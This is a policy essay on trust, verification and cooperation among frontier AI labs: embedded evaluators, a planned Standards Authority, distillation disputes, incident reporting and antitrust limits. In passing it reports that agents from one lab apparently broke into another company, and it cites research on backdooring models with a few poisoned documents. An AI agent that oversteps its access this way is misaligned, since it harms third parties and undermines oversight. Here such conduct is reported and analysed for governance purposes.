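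Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to admit a team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports some of the terms. A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines those agreements in detail.

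| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Outside evaluators | METR (six people), SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research (six people for four months), METR, Goodfire and Transluce |
| Access | Offices, company equipment and internal tools for METR | Selected models, code, data, monitoring records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

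Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI some control over the evidence, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. METR's first assessment, for example, covers misbehavior in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but its agreement does not clearly allow it to follow something odd into other projects, as an employee could. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord,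 without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz sees this as a retreat but hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access. The reports that Apollo and METR publish over the next few months should make it easier to tell whether the agreements are a retreat or a step toward that access.

Some of the evaluators may not meet the conditions in the September letter. Accenture, a consulting company, has sold services based on Claude since it formed a partnership with Anthropic in 2025, so it does other business with the lab it is evaluating. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI may have let a company partly owned by its rival study the inside of its models.

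METR has shown that it will criticize a lab that gives it access. On October 20, five days after Anthropic's announcement, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had been doing such reviews for about a year, so this one did not result from the new access.

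### The planned Standards Authority

On July 14, 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Hassabis proposed an American standards body to test the most powerful models before their release. Industry would provide most of the money so that the body could afford skilled staff and extensive computing power. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. is about to design an AI regulator* that the brokerage industry funds FINRA to oversee its own firms, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

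OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Lehane said the three companies had been talking for several weeks, so the talks had begun before Amodei's essay. He compared their work to airlines' cooperation on safety.

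On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Citing later reports, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. A working group was considering several well-known people for chief executive.

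The second function would go further than anything the labs have agreed on publicly. At present, each lab decides which incidents to publish and when. A common standard could require every member to report the same kinds of incident within the same period, so a lab that failed to report one would be breaking a rule.

The companies initially wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would therefore copy FINRA but without a government agency overseeing it, and nobody had specified what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

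The plan also has fewer participants than the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the three companies behind the authority. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea. Musk's company was not part of the plan either, although he supported Amodei's essay. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting the leading American labs write them, and accused those labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A standard that only the richest companies could afford to meet would help them against smaller competitors such as Cohere, whatever its effect on safety.

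By early December the three companies had not announced the authority's launch, and reports since late September have added little about its rules or staff, so it is still a plan.

### The American and Chinese governments

Nearly all of this cooperation was between American companies, although Anthropic's conditions for a pause included labs in more than one country. The American and Chinese governments took the first step toward cooperation between their countries. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

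The channel between the American and Chinese governments resembles the hotline of 1963, but a government usually knows what its own armed forces have done, whereas an AI accident may happen inside a private company. OpenAI needed several days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The two governments can warn each other only about incidents that their companies have noticed and reported to them.

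Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control.

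## Why do frontier AI labs distrust one another?

Several of the executives who agreed in September 2026 that AI development should slow down used to be colleagues. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Dario Amodei led research there before starting Anthropic. Their companies have since accused one another of abandoning promises, taking staff and stealing secrets. American labs also accuse Chinese labs of copying their models. Few of these disputes have ended with a clear finding about who was right.

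### Former colleagues

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He has said that they had their own vision of how to develop AI safely, and that they did not leave because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that people who work for insincere leaders are only contributing to something bad. OpenAI usually responds to complaints about its pace by saying that releasing models step by step gives society time to adapt to them.

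In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, but he declined. Altman returned within days. OpenAI later hired a law firm, which found that trust between him and the board had broken down but that his conduct had not required his removal. The rivalry was still bitter in February 2026, when Anthropic ran television advertisements mocking advertising in chatbots. Altman called them dishonest and said OpenAI would never run the kind of advertisements they depicted.

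Musk's quarrel with OpenAI went to trial. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes how the founders decided by 2017 that their nonprofit needed a for-profit arm to raise money. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. He had given OpenAI $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission and profiting from it. He wanted both men removed and up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. OpenAI answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, that his gifts came without conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had started about a year and a half before suing.

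On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival company. After a three-week trial, each side could therefore still believe that the other had lied. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

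Hostility between the labs' leaders does not always stop them from doing business. In February 2026 Elon Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but by September he was selling the company computing capacity and agreeing with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about safety.

### Hiring and trade secrets

California, where most of the American labs are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can therefore take years of experience in what works and what doesn't to a rival lab, as long as she doesn't take any files.

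In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs for a new team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told colleagues it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that Altman was being dishonest, because only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size. Meta had broken no promise by recruiting them, so this was hard competition rather than a betrayal. It still gives labs a reason to be careful about joint projects, where a rival's managers can find out who the best researchers are.

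In August 2025, Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on June 15, 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once but still had no plausible claim that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports. A judge at this stage assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so xAI's case against OpenAI was weak even by its own account. Waymo got much further against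 Uber because a misdirected email had shown it a circuit board that resembled its own. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

In early August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI's engineers had been buying as ordinary customers. An Anthropic spokesman told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had broken the company's terms of service by using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The terms barred customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

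Both accounts may be accurate, because a company that measures a rival's model to see how its own compares can also use the results to compete. Anthropic had already been wary of supplying OpenAI. In June 2025 it cut most of the access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding company OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

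Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models only weeks before the two labs published the results of testing each other's models. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated, and Anthropic said it would keep providing access for benchmarking and safety tests. The dispute showed that each lab could test the other's models only as long as the other agreed, and that the company being tested could decide what counted as safety research and what counted as competition.

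### Did the labs keep their promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more signed later. One commitment was to share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple scored lowest at 13.

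The scores for sharing information varied widely:

| Part of the commitment | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Joining a forum or other channel for sharing information | 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Using a channel that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Sharing information with governments | 2 |

Every company met the first requirement by belonging to a consortium run by a US government agency. Without that requirement, the average for information sharing falls from 53 to 38 percent. Most of the seven companies in the third row qualified because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so the score partly measures membership and is weak evidence of how much they told one another. The two companies that shared information with a government, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models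 directly.

Wang and colleagues measured how well an outsider could confirm that the companies had kept their promises. A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was only 17 percent, but a company may have good reasons to hide how it protects them. Some high scores mean little too, because companies that make no audio or images automatically passed several questions about labeling AI-generated audio and images. A rival outside the Forum is in much the same position as Wang and colleagues were.

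At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found across all the frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

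Stelling and colleagues found that company policies often qualified important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study assessed only documents, so a careful company with a vague policy would score worse than a careless one with a detailed policy. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which had helped propose the standard they used.

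The leading labs did much better in the first study than in the second, probably because vague promises are easy to keep. A company can meet a commitment to "advance AI safety research" by publishing a few papers. Even a reckless company could do that, so a rival can't learn much from the promise.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Some labs have made their safety commitments depend partly on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

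Anthropic had included a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it required before training or releasing more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to admit how dangerous the situation was and to press the US government to act. In 2025 Google DeepMind described some of the measures in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, saying that they would protect society only if every relevant company adopted similar ones.

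The case for these clauses is that a lab that is careful when its rivals are not may lose its position to them without making anyone safer. In the stag hunt described earlier, the clauses reduce what a lab loses by cooperating with a rival that defects. But they also mean that one lab's lapse can lead others to lapse. Suppose five labs have such clauses and each has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), and the other four may then relax their own safeguards. A lab can also misjudge its rival's safeguards, since it cannot see most of them, just as a tit-for-tat player can mistake an accident for a defection.

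Stelling and colleagues also worry about companies that measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. If each new model adds only a little to the existing risk, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

Labs have also weakened promises unrelated to any particular rival's behavior. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed mass persuasion from the severe risks its framework tracks and said it would address it through its rules for users. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet to exclude sophisticated theft by insiders. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies don't list and justify their revisions, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

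Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version of its policy no longer committed it to pausing alone. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside reviews of some reports. The report that METR criticized in October 2026 was one of these.

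A rival could conclude from this change that Anthropic sincerely prefers that everyone stop together, as its call for a joint pause four months later suggests, or that its promise was becoming a burden. Either way, the rival has learned that Anthropic will change a central safety promise when keeping it alone looks too burdensome, and it should probably assume the same of the other labs. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, so its rivals did not have to discover the change, much as Iran knew at once that the United States had left the nuclear agreement.

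California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vaguer.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes how Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers distilled a competitor's model in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They published the method in a paper. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict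 using their models' output to build competing models, but distillation itself is not illegal.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, and the White House followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

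In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. Their joint advisory (2026) alleges that the six companies took billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies got around American labs' restrictions on users in China by buying access through middlemen called "transfer stations", and they spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

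China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies had distilled Chinese models. There is some truth in this, as Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, so Thinking Machines could legally learn from it. The ministry defended distillation but did not explain the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described.

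Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, AsiaOne reports, but they made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The technical blogger Beren (2026) takes a similar view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He thinks examples from a stronger model are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese progress would not slow much without them.

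There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission, but much weaker evidence that they owe most of their progress to it. The agencies' advisory does not settle the second point, because the number of tokens a company took does not show how much they improved its models. The advisory also contains at least one doubtful date, since it says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

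Some of the proposed defenses could damage trust. The agencies advised American labs to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that the copies would be less useful. A customer whom a lab wrongly suspected would receive worse answers without knowing it. So might a rival's safety researchers, because their large batches of unusual questions can look like distillation. The agencies also advised the labs to share information about suspicious accounts with one another. A foreign competitor gives domestic rivals a reason to cooperate, as it did for American chipmakers in the 1980s.

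### Honesty, competence and incentives

A lab may fail to keep a promise because it never meant to, is unable to, or finds that doing so is no longer in its interest. Suppose a rival thinks a lab has a 90 percent chance of being honest, a 90 percent chance of being competent, and a 60 percent chance of still having incentives that favor the promise when the time comes. If these are independent, the chance that the lab keeps its word is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49 percent. Proof that the lab is honest would raise this only to 54 percent, still short of the two-thirds needed in the earlier stag hunt. Raising the chance that its incentives favor the promise to 90 percent would instead bring the result to 73 percent.

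Musk's lawsuit, xAI's accusations and the fraudulent Claude accounts all raise doubts about honesty. The best way to resolve these doubts is to have an outsider examine records and question staff, because a dishonest lab's own assurances are worth very little. The American and Chinese governments also need to agree on a rule about distillation, because a Chinese engineer may sincerely regard it as normal research when an American lab regards the same distillation as theft.

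A lab can doubt a rival's competence without doubting its honesty. In the days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own test, an inspector looking for lies would have found none, but better monitoring could have helped OpenAI find the source sooner. Labs that trust one another's honesty can help each other improve by sharing methods and testing each other's defenses. Without that trust, sharing is risky because a dishonest rival could use the knowledge to hide its activities or to attack.

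The conditional clauses and Anthropic's abandoned pledge mostly concern incentives. Anthropic has said that it wouldn't stop alone while OpenAI continued, so people can doubt that it would without suspecting it of lying. More friendly meetings between the two companies would not change that. The companies would need a penalty for continuing, or a reliable way for each to see that the other had stopped.

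## Which of these mechanisms would work between frontier AI labs?

Penalties and inspection are two of several ways to make cooperation between labs easier. Three researchers then at OpenAI worked out a more general list before the current disputes began. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe AI safety as a game in which each company either invests enough in it or cuts corners to move faster. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely:

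- **High trust:** each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate (p).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot when both cooperate (R).
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates alone (S).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by cheating one that cooperates (T).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly when both cut corners (P).

In the stag hunt described earlier, a lab had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would cooperate before it cooperated itself. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point (raising R from 4 to 5 or S from 0 to 1, or lowering T from 3 to 2 or P from 2 to 1) reduces that threshold to one half. Labs can therefore make cooperation easier by changing the payoffs, even if they cannot make each other more trustworthy.

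Askell and colleagues wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and they acknowledge that it simplifies. In practice, companies can cooperate to varying degrees, cut corners without realizing it, or disagree about whether anyone has broken an agreement. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, as they are now, because a small shortcut can then change who is ahead.

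### Do the labs expect another round?

Frontier labs deal with one another often. They test each other's models, compete for the same staff and are planning common standards. But repeated dealing keeps rivals honest only if they expect it to continue. In 2019 Askell and colleagues thought the case for a definite finish line was speculative, and that AI development might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which there is always another round. They added that very rapid progress could make it more like a game played once. By 2026 the labs' leaders took the possibility of such rapid progress seriously. In September OpenAI cited a warning by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the potential for recursive self-improvement calls for "extreme caution".

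Suppose a lab values next month's payoff at 99 percent of this month's, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will win the race for good within two years. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the lab does better by keeping a promise if its rivals would respond to cheating within 17 months. But a lab that secretly keeps training during a pause might win the race. If that prospect raises T to 20, its rivals would have to respond within two months for keeping the promise to remain the better choice.

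Outsiders could detect some cheating quickly. They can test a new model on the day of its release to see whether it has the safeguards its developer promised. A secret training run would be harder to detect, because outsiders can't test the model until the lab releases it, if it ever does. Employees might reveal the run, since researchers at different labs know one another and often change jobs. But as AI does more of the work of developing AI, fewer people may need to know about such a run.

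Repeated dealing suits promises about products already on sale, such as a promise to fix a weakness that a rival has reported, but it gives much less support to a promise to slow down. In July 2026 the legal publication Lawfare quoted a leading lab as saying it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

### Lending staff without giving away secrets

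Exchanges between frontier AI labs would do less to create professional respect than the exchanges between American and Russian weapons designers did in the 1990s. The weapons designers had to meet before they could judge one another's competence, whereas many researchers at rival AI labs have already worked together. More than 1,200 lab employees signed the same statement about slowing development, and *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes Silicon Valley house parties as famous places for ideas to spread between competing companies. Exchanges could still show a lab how carefully its rival works when nobody outside is watching.

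Labs have good reason to refuse such visits. A visitor who sees how a rival trains its models learns its most valuable secrets, and California law lets her take a job with another competitor soon afterward. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count insiders among the greatest threats to a lab's models and point out that one person could copy years of research within minutes. They cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They recommend government-style background checks for staff in sensitive jobs and limiting each person's access to the information they need. Some of these researchers work for a company that sells security assessments to labs, so they stand to gain from stricter security, but the conviction shows that insider theft does happen.

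Labs could reduce the risk by lending staff to a neutral organization instead of to each other, as chipmakers did with SEMATECH and nuclear utilities do with INPO. Engineers from several labs could build jailbreak tests and try them on a model whose weights are already public, so none of them would need to see a rival's unreleased work. A lab could still lose the people it lent, but it runs that risk with all its staff.

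Labs should not try to solve the hiring problem by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies end their agreements not to cold-call one another's employees.

### Who should receive accident reports?

AI labs have less reason than nuclear utilities to prevent one another's accidents. A catastrophe at one lab would probably bring restrictions on the others, but its customers could also switch to them. Suppose a rival's accident would cost a lab $2 billion through new restrictions and bring it $1.5 billion in business from the rival's customers. A report that lowers the chance of that accident by one in a thousand would be worth $500,000 to the lab, compared with $2 million if customers could not switch. Labs will report little unless reporting is cheap and safe.

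Two proposals from 2026 call for a dedicated center like those that banks, hospitals and energy companies use to warn one another about security threats. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance among measures to improve AI security. The proposed center would collect reports of attacks, accidents, near misses and newly found weaknesses. Membership fees could pay for it. Gekker and colleagues specify several protections:

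- The center would hide details that reveal how a member's models work, and members could use what they learned only to reduce risk.
- Labs that report in good faith could receive protection from lawsuits, and a legal safe harbor could deal with worries about competition law.
- Government agencies would exchange warnings with the center without seeing secret details of models.

They put speed ahead of completeness, because a weakness that matters today may be irrelevant within months. They also warn that the center would need strong security of its own, since a thief could learn from it how to attack every member.

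Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the Department of Homeland Security set up a center whose members would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, four cloud-computing providers, and security agencies including the NSA and FBI. The companies would report incidents and new methods of attack. The agencies would tell them which foreign groups were responsible and warn them of attacks in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan had also called for a center, but they object that that center would serve industries that use AI and leave out the companies that develop AI.

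This design is better suited to a lab that has been attacked than to one whose own agents have attacked somebody else. The second lab would be confessing to a group that included the FBI. Labs could instead report their own mistakes to an organization with no power to punish them, as pilots do with NASA, and that organization could pass on the lessons without naming the lab.

NASA's other protection, removing names, would work less well for labs. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but only a handful of labs could have written one about an unusually capable unreleased model. INPO's approach may fit better, since its members know whose plant a report describes but must keep it confidential. This confidentiality should have exceptions, as NASA's does. For example, a lab that breaks into another company should have to tell the victim.

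### What outsiders can check

Inspection would do most to support a pause, but the methods for checking a lab's promises differ widely in maturity.

| What a lab says | How outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its released model has working safeguards | Test the model | Weaknesses the tests do not reach |
| The model it sells is the one evaluators tested | Compare digital fingerprints | Faults already in the tested model |
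| It trained the model on the declared data | Examine training records | False records, or a few harmful documents among billions |
| It has no large training run under way | Measure computing use and inspect data centers | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Its staff follow its safety policy | Read internal records and interview staff | Evidence the lab withholds |

Outsiders already test released models routinely. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that labs keep signed digital fingerprints from each stage of a model's training and check them against the models in use. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the code, so this check could reveal a secret substitution. But an evaluator would still need to know that the fingerprint came from the model customers are using.

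Training records are harder to check. Researchers have proposed ways to verify that a model came from a particular set of data, but reading samples of the data is not enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, in models of very different sizes. An inspector who read a million documents chosen at random from a billion would have about a 22 percent chance of seeing any of the 250.

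To verify a pause, inspectors would mainly need to know how a lab uses its computing power. Counting chips is not enough, because a lab uses the same kinds of chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that methods for securely measuring how chips are used were still at an early stage. The equipment would have to resist tampering, and inspectors might also need to track shipments of chips.

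Occasional visits may also be too slow. Suppose a lab hides a three-month training run in one of its 20 data centers, and inspectors visit four at random each month. Even if they always recognize the run, they have only a 49 percent chance of finding it before it ends. Continuous measurement would be more likely to catch it but might reveal more of the lab's business.

Inspectors in a data center might also learn about its security systems or the weaknesses of its hardware. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory with cameras and other sensors of limited resolution. The country being observed can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. A meter in a data center could similarly report how much computing a training run used without revealing the model or the data. Until such equipment is ready, labs will have to rely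 heavily on people with inside access, such as embedded evaluators, who can ask why a group of chips is busy but can check only the sites and records the lab shows them.

### Would a standards authority have enough power?

Askell and colleagues, following King and Lenox, suggest that INPO did better than Responsible Care because a regulator backed it. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning starts with less power than INPO had.

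| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every US company that operates a nuclear plant | Members of the main chemical trade association | Three labs so far |
| Penalties | Higher insurance rates, complaints to directors, suspension | Mild pressure from other members | Not yet specified |
| Government backing | A regulator that can close plants | None that enforced its rules | None planned |

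The labs outside the authority may matter most. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest on keeping the 2023 White House commitments, so the authority would begin with the companies that probably need its rules least. A lab that didn't join could gain customers by releasing models without the delays that members accept. This would increase what Askell and colleagues call the members' exposure and tempt them to leave.

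Government backing could help with both problems. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI proposed that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. If the authority could pass its findings to an agency with power to act on them, members would have more reason to take its criticism seriously. That agency could also apply the same standards to labs that had not joined.

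The authority could use weaker penalties in the meantime. It could publish the names of labs that fail its tests, and large customers could refuse to buy from them. Banerjee and Aarne want government buyers to use voluntary security standards as a benchmark, which would give labs a financial reason to meet them. Insurers could charge a lab more after a bad report, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. None of this requires a new regulator, but the authority would have to share findings that its members might prefer to keep private.

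### What competition law allows

US competition law could make some of this cooperation illegal, because the labs are competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

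Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks courts would probably allow labs to test each other's models and share incident reports. The legal risk grows if they also reveal release dates, prices or product plans. Even access to an unreleased model might let a rival infer some of this. An agreement to charge a minimum price for safer models would be much riskier, even if the labs planned to spend the extra revenue on safety research.

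A joint pause is the hardest case because it limits output. Felstead considers four versions from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Each lab decides by itself to pause when a model fails a safety test. Without an agreement, there is probably no violation.
2. The labs sign a contract to pause together. Courts might condemn this automatically as a limit on output.
3. Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to stop if any lab's model fails. This could have much the same effect as the second version, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs defend it.
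4. A law requires the labs to pause. Obeying it would not violate competition law.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as the 1984 law that preceded SEMATECH, protects some joint work. It covers joint research, testing and exchanges of research information, so it would probably cover the design of shared safety tests. The act guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict what partners sell, so it probably would not protect an agreement to pause. It also excludes exchanges of price and cost information that the research does not need.

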